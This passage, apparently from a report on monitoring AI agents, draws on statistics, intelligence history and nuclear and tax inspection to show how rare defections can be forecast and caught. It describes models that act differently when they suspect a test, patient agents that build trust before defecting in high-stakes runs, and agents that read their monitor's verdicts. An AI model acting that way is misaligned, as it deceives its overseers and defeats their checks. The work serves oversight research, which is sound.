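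They call the chance that a query brings out the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. To estimate it, they sample many replies to the same query or, for a specific text, compute directly how likely the model is to produce it. A probability of one in a million is invisible in an ordinary test, which records one harmless reply and moves on. Next they look at the few queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records, suggests how the highest value should grow as queries are added. If *p*<sub>max</sub> is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries, then approximately

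−ln(−ln *p*<sub>max</sub>) = *α* + *β* ln *n*

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the test data. In other words, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of *p*<sub>max</sub> by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the factor is 0.74. The exponent shrinks from −6 to about −4.4 at 10,000 queries, −3.3 at 100,000 and −2.4 at a million. The worst of a million queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 270 tries, although a tester who sampled one reply to each of the first thousand would almost certainly have seen nothing.

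Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries, for behaviours that included giving dangerous chemical instructions and taking power-seeking actions. The method worked when the number of queries increased by up to a thousandfold, and 86% of the forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. An error that large would be unacceptable in most engineering, but when an event's rate could otherwise be anywhere between zero and 0.3%, an estimate within a factor of ten is real progress and may be enough to decide whether an expensive safeguard is worthwhile.

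The forecast depends on the test queries being a fair sample of those the model will meet later. The behaviour must also become gradually more likely from one query to the next, so that the worst test cases can be used to predict worse ones outside the test. This is probably true of careless or erratic misbehaviour. It may not be true of an agent that defects only above a certain level of stakes, because its probability of defecting could be practically zero in every test query and close to one in a situation the test never included, with no sign of this in the tail of the test results.

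Unrepresentative tests can mislead developers about monitors too, as AISI's range of miss rates for a single monitor, from 0.2% to 23%, showed.

### When a model suspects a test

A forecast can also fail because the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of evaluation transcripts and records of real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use 83% of the time. The human comparison group reached 0.92.

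An AUC of 0.83 could be enough for a model to defect, even though it would often be wrong, because like the agent in Kovařík and colleagues' example, it would only have to recognise real use occasionally. If its suspicion levels in tests and in real use follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUC of 0.83 puts their means about 1.35 standard deviations apart. An agent that set its threshold to mistake only one test in 1,000 for real use would still recognise about 4% of real runs. If it defected whenever it judged a run to be real, a developer would expect to see one defection in 1,000 tests, but the agent would defect in about 40 of every 1,000 real runs.

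Models also voice suspicion without being asked. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. Such figures are hard to interpret, since a model may suspect a test and not mention it, or mention it and behave no differently. They are also incomplete without the matching figure for real use. Let *r* be the share of tests in which a misaligned model suspects a test, and *m* the share of real runs in which it does. If it behaves well whenever it is suspicious, and otherwise treats tests and real runs alike, then

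rate observed in tests / rate in real use = (1 − *r*)/(1 − *m*)

If the model is suspicious in 90% of tests and 10% of real runs, tests show only a ninth of the true violation rate. If it is suspicious in 90% of both, tests show the true rate, and the suspicion prevents most violations. A high rate of suspicion in tests is therefore alarming only when the model is less suspicious in real use, and a developer can't tell whether it is without measuring both.

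Making tests more realistic lowers *r*. Running some of them within ordinary work raises *m*, because the agent then has reason to think any run might be a test. Either change brings the two rates closer together. These changes are needed especially in high-stakes runs, where realistic tests are hardest to build.

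## Histories of surprise attack

Thomas Hughes, who had run the US State Department's intelligence bureau, told a story in *The Fate of Facts in a World of Men* (1976) about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues told him that war was coming. He always replied that it wasn't, and he was wrong only twice.

His forecasts were right in 46 of 48 years, or 96% of the time, and the two exceptions were the world wars. A colleague who forecast war every year would have been right only 4% of the time. Yet a government would have done better to listen to that colleague if being unprepared for a world war is more than 23 times as bad as preparing for one that doesn't come. The researcher's score didn't reflect this because it counted every year equally.

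Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce stakes close to those of a war, so we have to look to history to see how organisations interpret a long period without an attack when an adversary can choose when it ends.

### October 1973

In 1967 Israel occupied the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Egypt and Syria wanted back. It held the new lines with a fairly small regular army and relied on reservists for a full-scale war, so it needed enough warning to call them up. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, did not tell the army to expect war until 4.30 that morning, and he predicted it would start at 6 p.m.

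The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), traced the failure first of all to what Israeli officers called "the conception". This held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The conception was a theory of what Egypt needed before a war would be worth fighting, not an estimate from past events, and it may once have been correct. But Egypt had since settled for crossing the Suez Canal and holding a strip of land within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles, which it could do without controlling the skies. Israeli intelligence did not notice that Egypt's threshold for going to war had fallen.

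Israeli intelligence officers interpreted Egypt's preparations for war in light of its frequent military exercises. In the days before the war, the forces on both fronts were larger than Israel had ever seen there and faced the front lines. The Agranat Commission found that intelligence officers explained the Syrian forces as defensive and the Egyptian ones as part of an exercise, like others that Egypt had held in the same place. Saad el-Shazly, Egypt's chief of staff, later wrote that Egypt had called up its reserves 22 times earlier that year and sent them home again.

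In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Zeira thought this unlikely, but David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, raised the army's readiness anyway and kept some of the measures in force until August. No attack came. In his autobiography, *In Search of Identity*, the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat wrote that he had never meant to attack in May and had staged the preparations as a deception. He also quoted Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, as complaining that Egypt had made him mobilise twice, at a cost of $10 million each time. Sadat had an obvious reason to describe a postponed war as a trick, so it is unclear how much of the alarm he planned. Either way, Israel had spent the money, and Zeira gained authority because he had doubted the warning.

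Several people saw the danger that autumn. Extracts from the commission's report, which the *Journal of Palestine Studies* printed as *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974), describe how officials handled their concerns. On 24 September, the general commanding the northern front told the General Staff that the growing Syrian deployment would give him too little warning of an attack. Dayan visited the Golan two days later, and the army sent some extra tanks and guns. On 3 October, Zeira's deputy for research told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that a joint Egyptian and Syrian war did not seem likely, and nobody present disagreed. Meir put the situation on the agenda for the next regular cabinet meeting, on Sunday 7 October, which turned out to be the day after the war began.

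Lower-ranking officers could be punished for disagreeing. Keinon, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, reports from the commission's declassified records that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. King Hussein of Jordan may also have warned Meir when they met before the war, but people still dispute exactly what he told her, according to Brookings' *Enigma*.

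By Friday 5 October, intelligence officers had begun to doubt their own view, but their summary still put the chance of war at "low" or "lower than low". Zeira also chose not to use further means of collecting information that he had available. The Agranat Commission called this exaggerated caution and connected it to his confidence in the conception. He thought war unlikely, so he saw no need to look harder and found little to change his mind. An AI operator who sets a threshold by past detections can fall into a similar loop.

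He had also promised the army that he would always be able to warn it in time. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army had based its defence on it and had no detailed plan for holding off a full attack on both fronts with regular forces alone. Meir approved full mobilisation at 9.25 a.m. on the day of the attack, less than five hours before it began. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

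Elazar lost his post too. The commission thought he should have recommended a partial call-up of reserves at the start of that week, to keep Israeli forces in proportion to those opposite, and an extensive one on the Friday morning, even if Egypt's and Syria's intentions were still unclear. This standard, similar to the cost-weighted threshold, bases readiness on what the other side could do, so Elazar could have met it without deciding whether Zeira was right.

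### 7 October 2023

Almost exactly fifty years later, Hamas, the Islamist movement that had controlled Gaza since 2007, sent thousands of attackers into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to Michigan Public (2025). Hamas fired 3,889 rockets and launched 57 drones to cover the border breach, according to Israel Defense Forces (IDF) figures in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. The IDF and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, published summaries of their own inquiries in February and March 2025.

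Israel had Hamas's plan of attack in advance. Investigators concluded from captured documents and the interrogation of Hamas members that the group began discussing a large assault after its 2014 war with Israel. DW reports that Yahya Sinwar, who became the group's leader in Gaza in 2017, then led the development of a plan to surprise the Israeli division around Gaza and take hostages. Israeli officers called the plan "Jericho Wall". Accounts differ on when they got it. Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* and the Shin Bet give 2018, while JNS reports that military intelligence obtained it in 2022. Different agencies may have received different versions. In all these accounts, intelligence officers thought the plan unrealistic. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the military's chief of staff had never heard of it.

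It looked unrealistic partly because Hamas had never done anything like it. None of the four major rounds of fighting between Israel and Hamas from 2008 to 2021 had included a mass ground assault from Gaza. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) describes a cycle of limited operations that left the military believing it could contain Hamas or wear it down gradually. After the eleven-day war of May 2021, the military also believed it had deterred Hamas and largely dealt with the group's tunnels. Officers saw Sinwar as a pragmatist, and FDD (2025) notes that they concentrated on Iran and on Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon.

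Unlike the agent with a clean record in the earlier examples, Hamas had a long record of violence, and Israel was well prepared for the kinds it had seen. Such a record is in some ways a harder problem than a clean one, because a developer that regularly catches small violations may come to believe its monitoring would catch a large one too.

Hamas encouraged the impression that it wanted quiet. In an English summary that the Israeli military gave to NPR, investigators wrote that officers had assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", and that, in hindsight, Hamas had systematically used deception to reinforce that assumption (NPR, *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack*, 2025). Hamas publicly sought a ceasefire, and it largely stayed out when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller Gaza group, in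 August 2022 and May 2023.

It is hard to say how much of this restraint was deception. DW reports that Hamas considered carrying out the plan during the May 2021 war but did not. It may have been saving the attack for a better moment, or it may not have been ready. An observer who counts attacks could not distinguish either case from deterrence.

Some people inside Israeli intelligence read the evidence correctly. IDA quotes an email from Sergeant "V" of the signals intelligence unit to the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division and others. V had followed Hamas's training and wrote that its forces had practised the Jericho Wall plan and knew how to carry it out. "It is no longer a plan only on paper," V warned. V saw the exercises as evidence of what Hamas could now do, but an officer who had watched many exercises end harmlessly could take the next one as routine.

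The signs on the last night were also ambiguous. Israeli officials have said that dozens of phones in Gaza with Israeli SIM cards became active in the hours before the attack. By some accounts, Hamas had done this before without attacking. Senior officers discussed the signs by telephone during the night, thought they might mean another exercise, and did not put the border forces on full alert. The attack began at about 6.30 a.m.

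A later review committee listed the decisions of that night and the deployment of forces among six causes of the failure. Israel National News reports that the committee did not attribute the surprise to a lack of intelligence, since units had already gathered high-quality information. The committee's two findings most relevant to monitoring were the failure to engage with the Jericho Wall plan and a lasting gap between the threats the military had defined and its preparations for them. An officer could reasonably have thought the plan unlikely to be used in any given month, but that did not justify leaving the border without a defence against it.

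### Agents saved for the Normandy landings

British intelligence is one of the few attackers to have described how it built up trust that it later exploited. The Oxford historian J. C. Masterman wrote the report in 1945 and published it in 1972 as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*. During the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, turned captured German spies into double agents, who kept reporting to Germany under British control. Masterman (1972) explains that earlier armies had generally used double agents for a single, temporary trick, whereas the British ran them for years and postponed the benefit so that it would be large.

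A new agent could not tell an important lie. Masterman writes that building up an agent took months at least and often years, and that the agent usually had to report truthfully for a long period first. During that time the agent was a liability, because true reports helped the enemy. The larger the eventual deception, the more true information Britain had to give away beforehand. Masterman compares choosing when to use an agent to owning shares in a doubtful gold mine, where a cautious investor sells after a small rise and only one who risks losing everything can make a fortune.

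From January 1941, the Twenty Committee met every week to decide which true information each agent could send. If a German officer asked an agent with aeronautical training about an aircraft, the agent had to give some answer or lose credibility. But the answer could not be worth more to Germany than the agent would later be worth to Britain. The committee also compared the agents' reports so that they did not contradict each other too plainly. Masterman judged that the losses were usually modest, because many agents became established without giving away anything especially secret.

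The most successful was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard with the code name GARBO. According to MI5's web page *Agent GARBO*, he persuaded the Germans that he had 28 sub-agents, all imaginary, and by 1944 they completely trusted a whole group of such agents. That January they told Pujol that they expected a large invasion of Europe. Three days after the Allies landed in Normandy in June, he reported that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks, though his message was only one part of a wider deception that included a fictitious army group in south-east England.

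Axelrod and Iliev compare their model of when to strike with the choice of when to use a double agent. Double agents also behaved like the enemy in Sobel's theory of credibility. German officers who checked GARBO's reports against the facts would often have found them accurate. Each check made the officers more confident in him, though an agent under British control would have passed as easily as a loyal one.

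Agreement between agents was no better as evidence, because one committee had approved all their reports. Masterman lists six likely sources of German information about Britain, including aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages and prisoners of war. Britain claimed to control only the agents, so a German analyst would have learned more from one good photograph than from ten more agents. AI developers have a similar reason to be careful when copies of one model, or a monitor built from it, are used to check each other's work.

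Masterman also records a mistake in the other direction: for much of the war, the British assumed that Germany had other agents in the country who could check the double agents' reports. They had some reason to think so, because the German consul in New Orleans had told one recruit to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until a contact approached. The British realised only slowly that there were hardly any independent agents, and Masterman regretted the opportunities they had missed through caution. Belief in checks that did not exist had discouraged some lies, which is modest support for the idea that an agent responds to the audits it believes in.

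He warned readers not to expect such luck again. Secret sources had let the British see that reports reached Berlin and that the Germans believed them, an advantage few deceivers have. An AI agent that could read its monitor's verdicts would have a similar advantage.

### Signals, noise and false alarms

The best-known explanation of why organisations miss surprise attacks comes from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of Japan's attack on the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages at the time. Wohlstetter argued that the United States had plenty of signals, or evidence that pointed to the attack, but far more noise, or evidence that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Many signs suggested a Japanese move in South-East Asia, which also came, or against the Soviet Union, which did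 not. The signals became easy to pick out only after the attack.

Earlier false alarms make real warnings harder to recognise. Army commanders in Hawaii ordered a full alert in June 1940, and no attack came. In December 1941, more than an hour before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, the destroyer *Ward* reported that it had fired on a submarine near the harbour entrance. The navy had received many mistaken submarine reports, so officers asked for confirmation and were still waiting for it when the attack began.

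It is reasonable to trust an alarm less after several false alarms, but an adversary may control how many there are. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that something will happen on the next occasion when it has not happened on the previous *n*. The estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). After one harmless exercise, the estimated chance that the next is an attack is one in three. After 22, it is one in 24, or about 4%. An army that intends to attack under cover of an exercise can lower the estimate as far as it likes by holding more harmless exercises first, without changing its intention.

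Even a 4% chance of attack might have been enough to justify an alert in October 1973. If an alert cost $10 million, it would have been worthwhile as long as a timely one could avert more than $240 million of damage. But no country could mobilise its reserves for two dozen exercises in a year without great disruption, and reservists would presumably have become slower to respond. Smaller steps would have been easier to repeat. Israel could have moved the regular tank units on the canal to their planned positions, or used the extra means of intelligence collection that Zeira held back.

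A count of false alarms can also mislead, because an alarm looks false if the enemy sees that its target is ready and calls off the attack. Nobody can say with confidence whether Israel's preparations affected Egypt's plans in May 1973, yet Zeira's reputation rose as though the alarm had been proven false. An AI operator has the same difficulty judging an audit that finds nothing.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an analyst's decision to warn and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. As evidence arrives, the analyst updates the probability of an attack by Bayes' rule and decides whether and how to alert a decision-maker. The model assumes that the two share preferences about false alarms and misses. That assumption would not have held for the Israeli officer who was reprimanded in 1973. An analyst who expects punishment for a false alarm, but would share the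 blame for a miss with everyone else, will warn too late even with a perfect estimate of the odds. Developers would create the same incentive if they judged their reviewers by the share of alarms that turn out to be real.

### Whether anyone could have done better

Wohlstetter attributes the problem to the evidence, but the political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures of warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders and less from analysts who overlook relevant facts. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Betts argued that reorganisation cannot prevent this, because the evidence is ambiguous, the judgements are mixed, and reforms decay with time.

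Betts considered the usual remedies, such as planning for the worst case or appointing a devil's advocate to argue the unpopular view. He concluded that leaders have too little time for some of them and that the others create new problems as they solve old ones. For example, if officials plan for the worst case every time, they soon stop treating the plans as information. They can also learn to ignore a devil's advocate whose job is to disagree.

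The Israeli cases give this pessimism some support. After 1973, Israel reformed its intelligence agencies so that military intelligence would no longer be the only body evaluating threats. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists six findings from the military's inquiry into October 2023 and notes that the Agranat Commission had already reached the first three: underestimating the enemy, missed warning signs and unprepared forces.

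Other writers think that calling these failures inevitable understates the responsibility of particular people. The Agranat Commission recommended removing Zeira, his deputy for research and Elazar. The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph has argued that Zeira let his superiors believe he had switched on special listening equipment in Egypt when he had not, so they took its silence as reassuring. If so, a single decision caused much of the failure. Ariel Levite challenged Wohlstetter more directly in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987). He argued that the United States had no really good evidence of an attack on Hawaii before Pearl Harbor, and that when it had good evidence of an attack six months later, it acted on it.

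Two articles in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune question whether the conception explains Israel's surprise in 1973. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces the idea to the five members of the Agranat Commission and points out that military planners cannot do without working assumptions. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* accuses the commission of bias. One of its members, Yigael Yadin, had recommended in 1963 that the prime minister hear from several intelligence chiefs, and he revived the proposal a decade later. The commission's diagnosis may well be right, but Yadin was likely to favor one that supported his existing proposal.

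The two sides have similar implications for someone designing a monitoring system. Even if Betts is right that leaders will always tend to discount warnings that contradict a long quiet record, organisations can take some decisions out of their hands. Israel could have had a standing rule to use every means of collection whenever the forces across the canal exceeded a certain size, whatever anyone believed about Egypt's intentions. Such a rule is the kind of commitment that helps the inspector in an inspection game. The evidence would still have been ambiguous, but Zeira could not have stopped the collection, however confident he was.

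### Midway

Levite had in mind the Japanese attempt to seize Midway, a small American atoll in the Pacific, in June 1942. By May, a naval codebreaking unit in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort could read parts of Japan's main naval code. The decoded messages described a large operation against a place the Japanese called "AF". Rochefort's team believed AF was Midway, but some officers in Washington suspected other targets.

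To test the idea, the Americans had the base at Midway send an uncoded radio message saying that its equipment for making fresh water had broken down. Soon afterwards, the codebreakers read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. In the threshold rule's terms, this evidence had an enormous likelihood ratio, because such a report was quite likely if AF meant Midway and extremely unlikely if it meant anywhere else.

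Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, sent all three of his available aircraft carriers to wait north-east of Midway. They sank four Japanese carriers and lost one. Nimitz took a serious risk, because the fleet could not have defended Hawaii properly if the intercepted Japanese messages had been a deception.

The Americans had better information than Zeira did in 1973, but they also responded differently to uncertainty. When the evidence was unclear and a mistake would have been disastrous, they ran a test that took little effort and could settle the question, whereas Zeira had a way to learn more and did not use it. Erik Dahl compares Midway with Pearl Harbor in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) and concludes that warning succeeds when intelligence is specific and decision-makers are receptive to it. Nimitz had specific intelligence and was receptive to it, probably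 in part because he remembered Pearl Harbor.

AI developers can run tests of this kind when a monitor's score is ambiguous. To be useful, a test must give different results for a harmless agent and an agent that is waiting for a chance to defect.

### The opposite error in Iraq

A government can also make serious mistakes if it learns to distrust an absence of warning signs. In 2002, US and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programmes to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis shows in *Why Intelligence Fails* that the agencies treated the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. In one memo, the CIA said years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors showed the production units were well hidden. Analysts also set aside aerial photographs that contradicted a key informant, because they believed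 the Iraqis had staged what the pictures showed.

The belief in concealment had become almost impossible to disprove. Bayes' rule shows where the reasoning failed. Suppose an analyst starts out 80% sure that a programme exists, and each search would have a 20% chance of finding it. After ten independent searches that find nothing, the analyst should be only about 30% sure. The probability would stay at 80% only if the searches had no chance of success. An analyst who believes that should have evidence for it, and the agencies had no recent series of exposed deceptions to cite.

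In 1998, a commission criticised US intelligence for assuming that foreign states could not adapt goods bought for other purposes. Jervis thinks analysts were partly correcting for this failure when they decided that Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, when in fact the tubes were for rockets. But he does not think the agencies were simply careless. Iraq had run such programmes before, had obstructed inspectors and had reasons to start again, so the conclusion was far more plausible than the alternatives. Saddam Hussein's behaviour was strange and self-defeating, which made it hard to predict.

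The Iraq case is a warning for developers worried about patient AI agents, because a developer who treats every clean record as proof that an agent is waiting to defect could never clear any agent. Jervis suggests that the intelligence agencies should have told policymakers how much their conclusions depended on an unproven belief that Iraq was deceiving them, tried harder to test that belief, and asked what would follow if they were already seeing most of what there was. A developer can do the same, and can also justify close audits of high-stakes runs by the stakes alone, without claiming that the agent is probably hostile. The United States and Britain went to war partly because of their suspicion, and their mistake did far more harm than an unnecessary audit would.

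### Reasoning from famous failures

Historians choose these cases because they ended in surprise attacks, so the cases can show how often a warning came before an attack, but not how often warnings come true. An official deciding whether to act needs the second figure, which also depends on the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose warnings precede 90% of surprise attacks but also occur in half of all quiet months. A warning is then only 1.8 times as likely before an attack as at other times. If one month in 300 brings an attack, a warning raises the probability for that month from about 0.3% to 0.6%.

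Nobody keeps a full list of the months when no attack came. Officials who correctly dismissed a false warning in 1971 or 2019 left historians little to write about. Histories also under-represent successful warnings, because an attacker who finds the opponent prepared may call off the attack. The American warning before Midway is well known because Japan went ahead with its attack.

Investigators also know the outcome before they start. An investigator who knows that Hamas carried out Jericho Wall can go straight to that document, but officers in 2022 had it among many other plans and threats, including some from Hezbollah and Iran. Investigators may also have a stake in the findings. The Israeli military examined its own conduct in 2025, and Zitun noted that calls for an independent inquiry remained blocked. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes a later panel on how the plan was handled, which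 could examine military officials but not political leaders.

States also differ from AI systems in how much is known about their intentions. Israel knew that Egypt, Syria and Hamas were hostile and was uncertain only about when and how they would act, whereas a developer usually doesn't know whether its agent has any harmful aim. The German officers who trusted GARBO are a closer comparison, because they had to decide whether an apparently loyal agent was loyal. But GARBO had people behind him who had planned the deception for years, and no one has shown anything close to that for an AI agent.

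The cases are most informative about the people watching for an attack, because those who review an AI agent's alarms face the same pressures as intelligence officers. But an intelligence service sees each crisis once, while a developer can put an agent through the same situation hundreds of times and vary the apparent stakes. The developer can also keep every alarm its reviewers dismissed and work out how often the dismissals were correct.

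## The records of nuclear and tax inspectors

An AI developer's position is more like a nuclear or tax inspector's than an intelligence service's. Inspectors monitor many similar items year after year, can check only some of them, and keep records of what they find. Nuclear inspectors look for a rare violation that would be catastrophic, while tax inspectors look for one common enough that researchers can run experiments on it. In both fields, information from outside the inspections has revealed large violations that inspectors missed.

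### Planning for the harm

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency calls it a diversion when a state secretly takes some of that material. Known diversions are so rare that an inspector who set priorities by past frequency would hardly inspect at all. The agency instead bases its priorities on what a diversion could lead to.

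The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" of each material, roughly the amount at which the possibility of a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. Inspectors have to visit more often where that time is short. The last column gives the 2001 edition's explicit goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

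| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

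The goal for metal is longer than the conversion time, so a fully prepared state could finish the components before the next inspection.

Nuclear inspectors commonly plan for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting a diversion. They also set a low false alarm rate in advance, such as 1%, to limit how many discrepancies they have to investigate. The 2001 edition of the IAEA Safeguards Glossary put this rate at 5% or less.

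Between 1988 and 1995 the agency wrote the Safeguards Criteria, rules that set how often and how intensively it inspects a facility based on the type of facility and the type and amount of material there. The rules are based on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else the agency knows about that state, so a long clean record does not reduce a state's inspections.

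The agency has since given the record some weight. If it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity anywhere in a state, it can inspect some facilities less than the Criteria would require. Its plan for each state also considers how well the state cooperates and how past inspections there have gone. This saves effort, but it makes the agency somewhat like the official in Sobel's model, who grows more trusting as accurate reports accumulate. The agency limits the risk of misplaced trust in two ways. It has to look for undeclared activity before it reduces inspections, and it does not judge a state's intentions when it maps the routes by which that state could obtain weapon material.

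### How many items to check

Suppose that a store holds *N* cans of plutonium and that a state has emptied *k* of them. An inspector measures *n* cans chosen at random. The first empty can escapes the sample with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it does, the second escapes with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. When *k* is small compared with *N*, each of these factors is close to 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance *β* that the inspector misses every empty can is therefore about

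*β* ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>

and solving for the sample size gives

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*<sup>1/*k*</sup>)

If four of 100 cans are empty and the inspector accepts a 10% chance of missing them all, the fourth root of 0.1 is 0.562, so *n* is 100 × (1 − 0.562), or 43.8, and the inspector measures 44 cans. The exact calculation also gives 44, because a sample of 44 misses all four empty cans 9.4% of the time and a sample of 43 misses them slightly more than 10% of the time. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, by Krieger and Burr, confirms that the IAEA's formula is an approximation of this kind.

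The calculation accounts for harm through *k*, the number of cans a state would have to empty to get one significant quantity. If each can holds 2 kg of plutonium, *k* is four. The next table gives the number of cans to measure in a store of 100.

| Plutonium per can | Cans needed for 8 kg (*k*) | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 16 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
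| 2 kg | 4 | 6 | 16 | 44 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 11 | 30 | 69 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 |

The rule does not use the number of past diversions. But sampling saves effort only when the violator needs several items. If a single can holds a significant quantity, inspectors must measure 90 of 100 cans to have a 90% chance of finding the theft. For the same reason, light spot checks on high-stakes runs would probably miss an AI agent that needs only one such run to do its damage.

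The rule also assumes that every can holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* drops this assumption and considers a state that takes a significant quantity from as few items as possible. Suppose the cans hold 2 kg on average but two of them hold 4 kg. The state can take those two instead of four average cans, which lowers the chance that a random sample of 44 finds at least one of the cans it took from 91% to 69%. An inspector who planned for the average can would overestimate the chance of detection.

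A state could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. A random sample of six would almost certainly include at least one of these, but a quick test that detects an empty can might not detect a missing tenth. So inspectors often measure many items roughly and a few precisely.

### When the measurement is too weak

The glossary separates the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of detecting the falsification once the item is selected. If an instrument detected a falsified can only one time in ten, an inspector who measured all 100 cans would still have only a 34% chance of catching at least one of the four falsified cans.

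Measurement error can be a bigger obstacle at plants that process nuclear material as powder or liquid. Inspectors there compare the recorded amount of material with the amount they measure, and test whether error could explain the difference. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 8 kg of plutonium, equal to one significant quantity. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the test raises an alarm only when about 18.6 kg seems to be missing, so it would detect a real loss of 8 kg 9% of the time. Accepting a false alarm rate of 5% would raise that to 26%. To detect the loss 90% of the time while keeping false alarms at 1%, the plant would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 2.2 kg. Having more inspectors repeat the same test on the same figures would not improve detection.

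### Iraq before 1991

These calculations apply only to material that inspectors know about. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found no diversion. But during the 1980s Iraq was building a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with major plants at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspections did not cover. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council gave them much wider powers to search.

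The inspectors had been right that the declared fuel was still there. But *N* in their sampling rule included only declared items, so even measuring every declared item would have revealed nothing about Tarmiya.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel for a single weapon, but the war interrupted it. Iraq had left this fuel alone for years, then prepared to take it once the stakes had risen sharply. This is close to what Axelrod's model predicts, although one case cannot show how common such behaviour is.

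The discovery of undeclared activities in several states led the agency to change its system. In 1993 it began a programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts such a protocol must declare more of its nuclear-related work and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors can also swipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which may reveal undeclared work.

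The protocol covers only the states that accept it. An undated IAEA publication, apparently from about 2021, counted 136 of them, more than two-thirds of all states with safeguards agreements. Some states have placed only particular facilities or items under inspection. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the agency's conclusion that the inspected items in India, Israel and Pakistan had "remained in peaceful activities". India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them, so the conclusion can be accurate even when a state has a weapons programme.

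It is harder to tell why so few states have diverted declared material. Inspections may have deterred them, most may never have wanted weapons, or those that did may have preferred undeclared sites. Iraq's costly secret plants fit the last explanation, but its declared fuel would have supplied very few weapons, so it might have built the plants even without inspections.

### Risk scores and random audits

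Tax agencies mostly audit returns where they expect to find unpaid tax. A typical system scores each return by how similar returns fared in past audits and sends the highest-scoring ones to auditors. This usually recovers more tax per audit than choosing at random. However, the score can reflect only violations that earlier auditors found, which creates the same kind of loop as setting a monitor's threshold by past detections.

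Random audits can break this loop because they include returns whose scores would not have triggered an audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses them to estimate total evasion and to help choose its other audits. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) studied 105,167 taxpayers whom the IRS had selected for random audits for the years 2006 to 2013. The IRS oversampled high earners, so 12,003 of these taxpayers, about 11%, were in the top 1% by income.

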